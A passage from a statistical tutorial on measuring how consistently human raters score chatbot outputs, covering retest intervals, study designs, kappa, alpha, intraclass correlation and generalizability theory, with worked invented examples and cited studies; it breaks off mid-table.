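If the second rating comes too soon, raters may remember their first scores and repeat them, which would make their personal views look firmer than they are. Suppose the raters in the invented example repeat a third of their scores from memory. Those scores would show no change, so the company would estimate the variance of occasion noise at 0.47 instead of 0.70. It would attribute the other 0.23 to stable taste, and estimate that variance at 0.53 instead of 0.30.

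A longer interval weakens memory but gives raters time to change their standards. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed 180 of their terms to the same workers twice, with gaps of a few minutes to a few days. Workers changed 37% of their ratings, and the changed ratings moved by an average of 1.27 points on a nine-point scale. The share of changed ratings grew with the gap, a pattern that fading memory and shifting standards would both produce. Li and colleagues (2010), as summarised by Abercrombie and colleagues, compared gaps of one week, two weeks and one month in a task that matched the words of a text with those of its translation. Self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew. Few people remember such decisions even for a week, so the later part of the decline probably reflects changes in how the annotators worked.

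Changes over months can also follow a pattern. In the repeated labelling of the myths, Shvets found that the expert used much the same sequence of labels each time but started it one step earlier or later. A calculation that treats every changed label as random would not detect this pattern.

Published studies offer little guidance on the best interval. In the review by Abercrombie and colleagues, 15 of 56 papers did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Their own experiment used two weeks, which is a reasonable default for chatbot answers, though much of the evidence for it comes from single words and short phrases. The closest comparison for longer texts is *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), in which workers rated the same summaries again after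 a week and changed their ratings by an average of 0.92 points. Researchers who use a single interval cannot tell how much memory of the first ratings affected the second, so those with enough resources could repeat some outputs after a day and others after two weeks.

Long intervals also cause raters to drop out. Of the 30 people who began the first task for Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. People who return may be more careful than those who drop out. Qiu and colleagues gave their annotators a $25 gift card for completing two rounds a day apart, and all eight completed both.

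### Separating the effects of order and time

When raters compare two responses, a researcher can swap the order of the responses for the second rating to check whether raters favour one position. But if the second rating also happens two weeks later, a changed choice could be due to either the order or the delay.

A two-by-two design separates the two effects. Suppose the company also asks its four raters to choose between the two systems' answers to each of the 100 prompts. It splits these 100 pairs at random into four groups of 25 and repeats each group under different conditions, with the following invented flip rates:

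| | Same order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| **Same session** | 10% | 16% |
| **Two weeks later** | 22% | 28% |

Each cell contains 100 repeated choices, 25 from each rater. The delay raises the flip rate from 13% to 25%, averaged over the two orders, and reversing the responses raises it from 16% to 22%, averaged over the two sessions. The margin of error for both differences is about 8 points, or somewhat more because each rater's choices are related. The delay therefore has a clear effect, but the order may have none. A study with only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find flip rates of 10% and 28%, but could not show how much of the 18-point difference was due to order and how much to delay.

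The design can also show whether the effect of reversal depends on whether the repeat is in the same session. If reversal raised the flip rate only within the same session, the new layout probably made it harder for raters to recognise the pair and copy their first choice.

The company should also rotate the groups of pairs so that each group falls in a different cell for each rater. Otherwise, a group with many close calls would raise the flip rate in the same cell for all four raters.

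### Deciding who rates which outputs

In a *crossed* design, every rater scores every output. In a *nested* design, each output belongs to one rater or one group of raters. The invented example is crossed, but the company could also have divided the work in either of the nested ways below:

| Assignment | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | All 200 outputs | All 200 outputs |
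| Nested by prompt | Both systems' outputs for prompts 1–50 | Both systems' outputs for prompts 51–100 |
| Nested by system | All outputs of system A | All outputs of system B |

Repeats can measure occasion noise in all three designs, because that only requires one person to rate the same output twice. However, nesting raters by system mixes differences in rater severity into the comparison between A and B. If raters 1 and 2 are stricter than raters 3 and 4, system A will look worse than it is. With a severity variance of 0.40, the false gap between the systems would have a standard deviation of 0.63 points, and adding prompts would not reduce it.

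Nesting by prompt avoids this problem, because each rater scores both systems equally often, and it takes half as many ratings as the crossed design. But the first 50 prompts may look harder than the rest only because their raters are stricter. Qiu and colleagues used a compromise: three of the eight annotators rated each of the 90 main pairs, and all eight rated three additional pairs. This overlap lets researchers estimate differences in severity without having every rater judge every item.

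The order of the work matters even in a crossed design, because raters tire and their standards drift. A *Latin square* is a schedule that puts each block of items in each position exactly once. The company could divide its 100 prompts into four blocks of 25, each with 50 outputs, and schedule them like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 3 |
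| **Rater 2** | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 1 | Block 4 |
| **Rater 3** | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 2 | Block 1 |
| **Rater 4** | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 2 |

Each block comes last for only one rater, so the ratings made by tired raters don't all fall on the same block. In this particular square, each block also directly follows every other block exactly once, which spreads out any influence of the preceding block. Each rater sees the outputs within a block in a separate random order.

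On the second occasion, raters 1 and 3 can swap schedules, and so can raters 2 and 4. The swap reverses each rater's block order, so each block has the same average position over the two occasions. Since every block again appears in every position, the company can still distinguish tiredness late in a session from a change between the sessions.

### Keeping records and fixing the analysis beforehand

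For each rating, the company needs to store who gave it, when the output appeared, when the rater answered, where the rating fell in the session, how any paired responses were ordered, and, if it is a repeat, which original it belongs to. Plank lists annotator identifiers and completion times among the metadata of a labelled dataset. Averages alone are useless here because nobody can match a rater's second score to the first without identifiers.

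Timestamps can suggest why agreement changes. In the study of Setswana tweets by Abdulmumin and colleagues, timestamps showed that the students labelled the same tweet less than a day apart on average in the first two batches, but more than 20 days apart in the last. The longer gap, rather than fatigue, may explain why their agreement fell.

Raters may spend less time on repeats without being any less careful, because repeats come later than their originals and raters can speed up as they go. In the text-versus-audio study by Broukhim and colleagues, readers got about 16% faster with roughly every six pairs, and listeners about 9% faster. Recording when each item appears, as well as when the rater submits an answer, also helps. Markiewicz and colleagues worked from the gaps between submissions and had to discard any under one minute or over 20 minutes, assuming that the annotator had skipped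 a text or taken a break.

Before collecting ratings, the researcher should write down how to measure self-agreement (the next section gives the formulas), how to treat ties, which raters to exclude and what to do about those who don't return. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In the similarity study, annotators gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats but came within one point in all 24. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the ratings could report either 67% or 100% agreement.

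The plan should also state whether repeats count towards the systems' scores. If only some outputs have repeats, including both ratings gives those outputs extra weight. The phrasing study and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of people's preferences between chatbot answers, left the repeats out of their main results. The phrasing study also stored some of its predictions in a public code repository before the tests were run, and labelled other analyses as exploratory.

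### Recalling ten participants after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. The 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used their stored memories. Participants chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

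Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same stored pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Someone who clicked at random would repeat their preference 40% of the time, because switching to "about the same" counts as a change. Participants chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

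The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable, though the idea is plausible. The gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, and more if some of the ten people were more consistent than others. The researchers still used the result as a reason to test their prediction models only on "much better" pairs. They describe their best model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%, but with 46 comparisons, the true consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%.

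In the study, people often changed their minds within days about answers to their own questions. The flip rate is probably higher for ordinary pairs, because the researchers had selected pairs with large differences. The design is also fully nested, meaning that each participant judged answers to their own questions and no one else rated the same pairs. The results therefore don't show whether a stable choice reflects personal taste or an answer that anyone would prefer. And if the two answers stayed in the same positions on the screen both times, a rater who habitually chose the left one would appear consistent.

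### Repeating pairs in reverse order within a session

Qiu and colleagues recruited eight annotators to rate the similarity of two answers from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). The annotators rated overall similarity on the first day, and meaning and form separately on the next. Each annotator judged 33 or 34 main pairs and saw three of them again later in the session with the two answers in the opposite order.

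Annotators gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. Inattention probably doesn't explain the changes, because on catch items, which showed the same answer on both sides, the annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements and a 4 in the other two. Someone clicking at random would get both catch items in a session right only 4% of the time.

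Three repeats per person are too few to show which annotators were more consistent. The three questions cannot be ranked either, since 16 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 47% and 82%. The study covers only one cell of the two-by-two design, same session with reversed order, so any change could have come from the delay or the reversal. The annotators rated about 83 items in roughly an hour over the two days, so the 12-item delay would have lasted only about nine minutes. Qiu and colleagues call this delay substantial, but memory may still have helped the annotators. Two different annotators came within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of cases, depending on the question, while the same annotator's repeat ratings always did. Some of this gap probably reflects lasting differences between people, but the study cannot show how much.

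### Testing for drift with 80 hidden repeats

The phrasing study has far more repeats per person but only two annotators. Each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled, in two batches. In each batch, 40 items from early in the annotator's order reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator changed 19 labels on the repeated items and the other changed 13. For each annotator, 11 of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", so they rarely reversed a clear verdict.

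Because each repeated output was rated once early and once late, the researchers could check for drift with *McNemar's test*, which compares the number of changes in each direction. The first annotator made seven changes to or from "annoying" (p = 1), and the second made two (p = 0.5). These results are weak evidence against drift. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only if there are at least six changes, even when they all go the same way, so the second annotator's result could not have been significant.

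The researchers also looked for drift in the first-time labels, which far outnumber the repeat labels. Items appeared in random order, so without drift the share of "annoying" labels should stay about the same throughout. The second annotator's share was 5%, 6%, 8%, 6% and 9% in successive fifths of the work. Their estimated odds of giving an "annoying" label were 2.5 times as high at the end as at the start (p = 0.07), which suggests drift but doesn't prove it. The first annotator reported growing more irritated by the phrase, but their share of "annoying" labels did not rise overall.

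This design measures the consistency of two people fairly well. Both co-wrote the paper and expected recent papers to annoy them more, though they did not know which items came from recent papers. Their results are weak evidence of how consistent other raters would be. Among the crowdworkers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so any two of them could have given a misleading picture of the group.

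## Computing how well raters agree with themselves

After the second occasion, the company has two ratings of each repeated output from each rater. The right way to summarise them depends on the type of data the raters entered, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) matches agreement statistics to data types. The guide covers agreement between different people, but the same formulas work for one person's first and second ratings.

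| What the rater enters | Example | Useful statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels | Type of error | Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered labels | Poor, fair, good | Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores | 1 to 7 | Within-rater standard deviation, repeatability coefficient, intraclass correlation |
| Two-way verdicts | Accept or reject, A or B | Flip rate, kappa, agreement on the rarer verdict |

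### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose one rater in the invented example accepts or rejects all 200 outputs on both occasions:

| | Accepted second time | Rejected second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted first time** | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| **Rejected first time** | 25 | 105 | 130 |
| **Total** | 70 | 130 | 200 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs that got the same verdict twice, here (45 + 105) / 200, or 75%. Some of that agreement would occur even if the rater never read the outputs. Someone who accepted a random 35% each time would match their own earlier verdict on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of the outputs. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

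κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.75 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.45. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals what chance would produce, and negative when it is worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing tasks with different numbers of labels. In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, crowdworkers kept 80.5% of their labels on a two-label task, deciding whether an expression referred to something, and 72.6% on a three-label task, deciding whether one sentence followed from another. If all labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and 33%, and the corrected figures would be 0.61 and 0.59. Most of the eight-point gap could therefore come from the number of labels.

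### When almost every label is the same

Kappa can be 0 even when two sets of labels are nearly identical. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, had two annotators check whether passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported 30 statements about the book. One annotator judged all 30 supported and the other judged 29 supported. They agreed on 96.7% of the statements, but chance agreement was also 96.7%:

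chance agreement = (30/30 × 29/30) + (0/30 × 1/30) = 29/30

The numerator of kappa is therefore zero. If both annotators had judged all 30 statements supported, kappa would have been 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The same would happen if a single rater labelled the statements twice and judged all of them supported both times. This is known as the *kappa paradox*.

Rehman and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. In the *Alice* example, the estimated chance agreement is 0.033 and AC1 is 0.966.

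Another result in the same study shows why kappa is still useful alongside AC1. An AI judge and the annotators gave the same label to 93.1% of 175 statements drawn from answers about a policy document. AC1 was 0.926 and kappa was −0.01. Rehman and colleagues call the agreement very strong and attribute the low kappa to the small number of unsupported statements. However, the two humans had a kappa of 0.615 with each other on the same statements, so the rarity of unsupported statements cannot fully explain the low kappa. The purpose of the check is to find unsupported statements, and the AI judge and the humans seldom picked out the same ones.

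A direct solution is to calculate agreement on the rare label separately. Suppose a rater flags 6 of the company's 200 outputs as harmful on each occasion, but only 2 of them are the same:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 |
| Agreement on "harmful": 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) | 33% |

The last row is the most informative for a company deciding whether it can rely on the flags. But it is very imprecise because there are so few flags, so the company should report the counts next to it.

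The expert who repeatedly divided Sumerian myths into segments faced a similar imbalance, because most lines do not begin a new segment. Shvets found a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries, much higher than for the segments' labels. Between 47% and 78% of the boundaries from one round fell exactly on a boundary from another, compared with 3% to 21% expected by chance. Percent agreement over all lines would have been much higher, because it includes the many lines where neither round had a boundary. But a boundary that moved by a single line counts as a disagreement in kappa, so these figures somewhat understate the expert's consistency.

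### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

If a rater changes a verdict from "good" to "fair", that is a smaller inconsistency than changing it from "good" to "poor". Ordinary kappa counts both as complete disagreement. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a rater labels 100 outputs twice:

| | Poor second time | Fair second time | Good second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor first time** | 18 | 6 | 1 |
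| **Fair first time** | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| **Good first time** | 1 | 9 | 20 |

The rater repeated 68 labels exactly, moved 30 by one step and moved 2 by two steps. With *linear* weights on a three-step scale, a one-step change earns half credit, so observed agreement is 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.83. Chance agreement, calculated with the same credit, is 0.60, so weighted kappa is 0.57. With *quadratic* weights, a one-step change earns three-quarters credit and weighted kappa is 0.65. Unweighted kappa is 0.50. A study needs to state which weights it used, because the same table can produce all three figures.

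The weights make sense only if the labels form a scale of quality. One question in a drug-discovery study described below had the labels "below target", "on target" and "above target", and the first and last both meant failure. The researchers acknowledge that weighted kappa does not strictly suit such labels.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

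In the accept-or-reject example, observed disagreement is 0.25. Expected disagreement, the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 400 differ, is 0.456, so alpha is 0.45. For two annotators with complete data, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not mathematically equivalent to it, though James describes the two as equivalent. Kappa uses the label shares from each occasion separately, while alpha pools them. If the rater had accepted 35% of the outputs on the first occasion and 50% on the second, with the same 75% agreement, kappa would be 0.50 and alpha 0.49.

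Alpha has the practical advantage of working with missing ratings, any number of raters and different kinds of data. But it does not avoid the paradox, since it is also exactly 0 for the 30 statements about *Alice*.

Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) used alpha to compare both kinds of agreement in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*. An annotator labeled 339 news texts by topic and later labeled them again without seeing the old labels. Alpha was 0.796 between the annotator's two rounds and 0.728 between this annotator and a colleague, so the annotator disagreed with their own earlier labels three-quarters as much as with the colleague's. The texts were balanced across 17 topics, so chance agreement was only about 6% and the paradox did not arise.

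Kuzman and Ljubešić note that 0.728 exceeds 0.667, a minimum that Krippendorff suggested. James cites researchers who consider such fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks. The threshold is also the same whatever the labels are used for. Inconsistency that barely affects an average over thousands of outputs could make a decision about a single output unreliable.

### How far a repeated score moves

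For scores, the most direct measure is the *within-rater standard deviation*, the typical size of occasion noise in points. To estimate it, the researcher subtracts each first score from the second, squares the differences and adds them up:

s = √(sum of squared differences / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of repeated outputs. The 2 is there because each difference contains the noise of two ratings. Here are five outputs scored twice by one rater:

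| Output | First score | Second score | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | | **7** |

The result is √(7/10), or 0.84 points, which matches the invented example because these scores were chosen to match it. An estimate from five real outputs would often be far off, since the 95% interval around this one runs from about 0.5 to 2.1 points. With the company's full 800 pairs of scores, the interval would run from 0.80 to 0.88.

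If a rater becomes stricter between the two occasions, the squared differences include that shift as well as random noise. The researcher can remove the shift by subtracting the average difference from each difference before squaring, then dividing the sum of the squares by 2(*n* − 1) instead of 2*n*. The shift is worth reporting separately.

The *repeatability coefficient* turns the standard deviation into a range that is easier to picture:

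repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × s

In the invented example, if the noise follows a bell curve, 95% of repeat scores will fall within 2.3 points of the first. So when a rater gives one answer a 5 and another a 3, occasion noise alone could explain the gap. For two different raters scoring the same output, the range is 3.3 points, because raters also differ in severity and stable taste.

Repeat scores usually vary less near the ends of the scale, where they have less room to move, and a single coefficient for the whole scale hides this. A researcher can check for the pattern by plotting the difference between each pair of scores against the pair's average, and can then report separate figures for different parts of the scale.

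### Intraclass correlation

A within-rater standard deviation of 0.84 points would be tolerable if outputs ranged widely in quality, but would swamp the differences between outputs of almost equal quality. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) compares the noise with the spread of the scores. For one rater's repeat ratings, it is

ICC = variance that stays the same / total variance

In the invented example, the variance in one rater's scores comes from output quality (0.80), stable taste (0.30) and occasion noise (0.70), for a total of 1.80. Severity adds nothing, because it shifts all of this rater's scores equally. Quality and taste stay the same on the second occasion, so the rater's self-correlation is (0.80 + 0.30) / 1.80, or 0.61. Two different raters share only the quality of the outputs, so the correlation between them is 0.80 / 1.80, or 0.44.

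These figures depend on which outputs the company chose. If it repeated only good answers, and the variance in quality fell from 0.80 to 0.20, self-correlation would drop to 0.50 / 1.20, or 0.42, even though the standard deviation of the raters' noise would still be 0.84. Reporting both the ICC and the standard deviation is therefore worthwhile.

The ICC has several forms, and the most important difference is how they handle a shift between occasions. A *consistency* ICC ignores a shift that affects all scores equally, while an *absolute-agreement* ICC counts it as disagreement. Suppose the rater scores everything one point lower the second time. With two occasions, this adds 0.50 to the variance in the denominator of the absolute-agreement form:

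| | No shift | One point lower the second time |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency ICC** | 1.10 / 1.80 = 0.61 | 1.10 / 1.80 = 0.61 |
| **Absolute-agreement ICC** | 1.10 / 1.80 = 0.61 | 1.10 / 2.30 = 0.48 |

Statistical software often labels the consistency form ICC(3,1) and the absolute-agreement form ICC(2,1). A simpler one-way form, ICC(1,1), doesn't distinguish between the occasions. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all three. If they are nearly equal, there is no sign of a systematic shift between occasions. If the consistency ICC is clearly larger than the absolute-agreement ICC, there is a shift, and the one-way form is misleading.

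This advice is useful because researchers have not settled on one form of the ICC. In *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) note that US guidance for medical questionnaires recommends ICCs without giving a formula, and that there is no consensus in the literature either. If a paper reports only "ICC = 0.61", readers can't be sure what it measured.

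Reporting only one form of the ICC can also hide the cause of a poor result. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores for AI-written mathematical modelling reports with experts' scores. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.673 for the paper's new scoring scheme and 0.012 for an older one, which gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10. A value near zero could mean that the older scheme scored every report too high or that its scores were only weakly related to the experts' scores. A consistency ICC would help distinguish these explanations.

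Pooling several raters' scores causes a different problem, because it counts differences in severity between raters as self-agreement. If the company put all four raters' pairs of scores into one calculation, a strict rater's low scores would match that rater's other low scores. The ICC would rise from 0.61 to 1.50 / 2.20, or 0.68, although no rater had become more consistent. The company can avoid this by calculating the ICC for each rater and averaging the results.

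### From a flip rate to an error rate

When raters give two-way verdicts, the flip rate is easy to calculate, but it is not the same as the rate at which raters make mistakes. Suppose a rater has a usual verdict on each output and departs from it with probability *e*. The verdict changes if the rater departs from it on only one of the two occasions, so the earlier formula for accept-or-reject verdicts applies, with *e* in place of *p*:

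flip rate = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

Solving for the error rate gives

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2 × flip rate)) / 2

| Flip rate | Error rate *e* |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 18.4% |
| 40% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 50% |

At low flip rates, the error rate is slightly more than half the flip rate, because either of the two verdicts could be the unusual one. An error here is only a departure from the rater's own usual verdict, which may itself be wrong.

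The formula assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent, which is false when raters remember their first verdicts. If a rater with a true error rate of 11.3% copies a third of the verdicts from memory, the flip rate falls from 20% to 13.3%, and the formula gives an error rate of only 7%.

It also assumes that every output is equally likely to cause an error, which is wrong when some are near-ties. Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers, chooses at random on 40% of them, and always gives the same verdict on the rest. The flip rate is again 20%, but the rater never departs from their usual verdict on the clear pairs and has no usual verdict on the others. Even a third round of ratings would not distinguish this rater from one who is equally likely to err on every pair, because 30% of the pairs would have a split verdict in either case. It is more useful to ask raters how strongly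 they prefer the answer they chose, and calculate the flip rate separately for strong and weak preferences.

Finally, the formula assumes that a rater is as likely to accept a bad answer as to reject a good one. Skimming breaks this assumption, because raters who skim miss flaws more often than they report false ones. Suppose 10% of the answers contain a serious flaw, and such a rater misses 30% of these flaws but wrongly reports a flaw in only 2% of the sound answers. The flip rate is about 8% and the formula gives an error rate of 4%, far below the 30% of flaws that the rater misses.

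With more than two labels, the formula needs adjusting, because a rater who errs both times can give two different wrong labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two annotators changed 20% of their repeated labels, on a form with four options. If errors were spread evenly over the other three labels, the error rate would be 10.8%, instead of the 11.3% given by the two-label formula. But most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", so a table of which labels replaced which is more informative than a single error rate.

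### Self-agreement in translation evaluation

Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers with self-agreement figures, more than half of which were about machine translation. Most of the papers that gave a reason for repeating labels cited quality control or checking raters' consistency, and none suggested that a rater's inconsistency could itself be informative.

In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked the minor and major errors in English-to-German translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. Two months later, the same annotators rated the same documents again in the same order. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their old ones, which was lower than the correlation of 0.48 between the scores of two different groups of annotators.

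In the simple score model, this should not happen, because people share with their earlier selves everything they share with others, and their stable tastes as well. Perhaps the annotators' standards changed over the two months, or they took less care the second time. Another possible reason is that the comparison between people used a separate group of translators, who marked more than twice as many errors per segment as the first group. If these translators worked more carefully, their scores would contain less noise and could correlate better with the first group's original scores than a hasty second round would.

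The study also shows that the choice of statistic can change the result of a comparison. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that annotators agreed with themselves more under their protocol than under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which specialists also classify every error. Their protocol has the higher Pearson's correlation (0.40 against 0.19), which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. But MQM has the higher Kendall's tau-c (0.21 against 0.15), which measures whether two sets of scores put the translations in the same order. Neither statistic would detect a change in strictness that shifted every translation's score by the same amount.

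Agreement on the errors themselves was also low. When the MQM specialists repeated their work, only 29% of the errors overlapped with one they had marked before, and only 8% also had the same severity and detailed category.

A newer version of the protocol has annotators score several translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested it with professional translators working from English into Japanese, and hid duplicate translations among the others. They measured the average absolute difference between two scores for the same translation, on a scale of 0 to 100:

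| Protocol | Same annotator | Different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary protocol | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| New instructions, one translation at a time | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| **Larger study with other annotators:** | | |
| One translation at a time | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| Two side by side | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Three side by side | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| Four side by side | 8.4 | 19.0 |

With the ordinary protocol, translators differed from their own earlier scores by about a third as much as they differed from each other. The figure in the invented example is 71%, so the translators were much more consistent with themselves than the company's raters were. If the differences followed a bell curve, 5.9 points would correspond to a within-rater standard deviation of 5.2 and a repeatability coefficient of about 14 points.

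Memory may have made the annotators look more consistent than they were. The duplicates appeared on other screens of the same document, and annotators could go back and change earlier scores. It is much easier to give consistent scores under these conditions than when rating the documents again after two months.

The new instructions, which describe what each range of scores means and offer only steps of five points, brought different annotators' scores closer together. Self-agreement improved from 5.9 to 5.5 (lower is better), but this change is too small to distinguish from chance, since the 99% margin of error on each figure is about one point. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which was the fastest option and had the lowest disagreement between people. The self-agreement results don't add support for this choice, because the figure for three translations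 was slightly worse than for one, though again within the margin of error.

### How little five repeated questions can show

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) evaluates ChatInvent, an AI agent that helps AstraZeneca's chemists design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts judged its answers to 30 questions, five of which appeared twice. They gave each answer one of three labels on each of four criteria: completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the agent had stayed within its intended role. Five experts, five repeated questions and four criteria produced 100 pairs of repeated labels. The labels matched in 82% of the pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.69. Granqvist and colleagues describe this as moderate to high self-consistency.

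If the 100 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the percent agreement would run from about 73% to 88%. But all 100 pairs come from only five questions. An answer that is hard to judge may lead several experts to change several labels, so 20 pairs about one answer contain less information than 20 pairs about different answers. A standard approximation for the effective number of pairs is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

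where *n* is the total number of pairs, *m* is the number of pairs per question and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same question. The correlation is unknown here. With a modest value of 0.2, the 100 pairs would be worth only about 21 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 61% to 93%. At the lower end, experts would change almost two labels in five, and at the upper end, fewer than one in ten.

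The overall kappa is also hard to interpret. Granqvist and colleagues measured agreement between the experts with Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters. It was 0.54 when they pooled the labels from all four questions on the form. When they calculated it for each question, it was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three. The pooled figure is higher than the average of the four because pooling counts differences between the questions as differences between the answers, much as pooling raters' scores makes differences in their severity look like self-agreement. This may also have inflated the self-consistency figure of 0.69.

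Researchers can calculate a more realistic interval with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the statistic each time. They should draw whole outputs, keeping all the raters' labels for each one together, because drawing individual labels would treat the 100 pairs as independent and make the interval too narrow. Even a bootstrap that draws whole outputs is unreliable with only five of them. If the study had repeated 25 outputs once, with one expert per output and all four scales, it would also have produced 100 pairs, but from five times as many outputs.

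## Splitting rater noise into its components

Self-agreement shows how consistent one rater is, but the company in the invented example ranks its systems by averages over four raters. To work out how reliable those averages are, and whether more raters or more repeats would improve them, it has to know how much each kind of noise contributes. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a method for this, *generalizability theory*, in a 1972 book. The researcher names the thing being measured and the conditions that could have been different, estimates a variance component for each, and uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be.

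### Naming what is measured and what could have been different

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1992, uses the example of an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. Each person writes essays on several topics, and several raters score every essay. Topics and raters are *facets*, sets of similar conditions that the investigator would accept as interchangeable. The investigator decides which conditions belong in each set. If one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters and another accepts high school teachers, a reliability figure from the first study is little evidence of reliability in the second.

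In the invented example, the company measures outputs, and the facets are raters and occasions. If the company wanted to know how reliably it measures the *systems*, prompts would be a facet too. Running each prompt several times would add the system's own randomness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) treats this randomness as a new source of error in tests where people work with an AI.

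The choice matters because the same ratings can carry information about one thing and none about another. In the SummEval dataset, experts and crowdworkers rated 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 articles. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance alone would produce. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, against 6% expected by chance, so the crowdworkers were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Their ratings would show some reliability across the 1,600 summaries but would be useless for ranking the systems.

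### Estimating the components

When every rater has scored every output twice, the company can estimate the components by hand from *mean squares*, which measure how much a set of scores or averages varies. Each mean square contains a known mixture of components. With the invented example's variances, the expected values are:

| What the mean square compares | Components in it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
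| A rater's two scores for the same output | occasion noise | 0.70 |
| Each rater's average for each output, after removing the rater's severity and the output's quality | occasion noise + 2 × stable taste | 1.30 |
| The outputs' averages | occasion noise + 2 × stable taste + 8 × output quality | 7.70 |
| The raters' averages | occasion noise + 2 × stable taste + 400 × severity | 161.30 |

The multipliers are the numbers of ratings behind each average: 2 for one rater and one output, 8 for an output and 400 for a rater. The company then solves for one component at a time:

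- occasion noise = 0.70
- stable taste = (1.30 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.30
- output quality = (7.70 − 1.30) / 8 = 0.80
- severity = (161.30 − 1.30) / 400 = 0.40

With only the first round of ratings, the top row of the table can't be calculated, because no rater has scored anything twice. The second row becomes occasion noise + stable taste = 1.00, which is one equation with two unknowns. Repeat ratings provide a second equation, because only occasion noise changes between a rater's two scores for the same output.

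Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this design on a subject where tastes are strong. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and to do it again a week later. About half the women had instructions to follow their own taste, and their ratings had these variance components:

| | Artworks | Faces |
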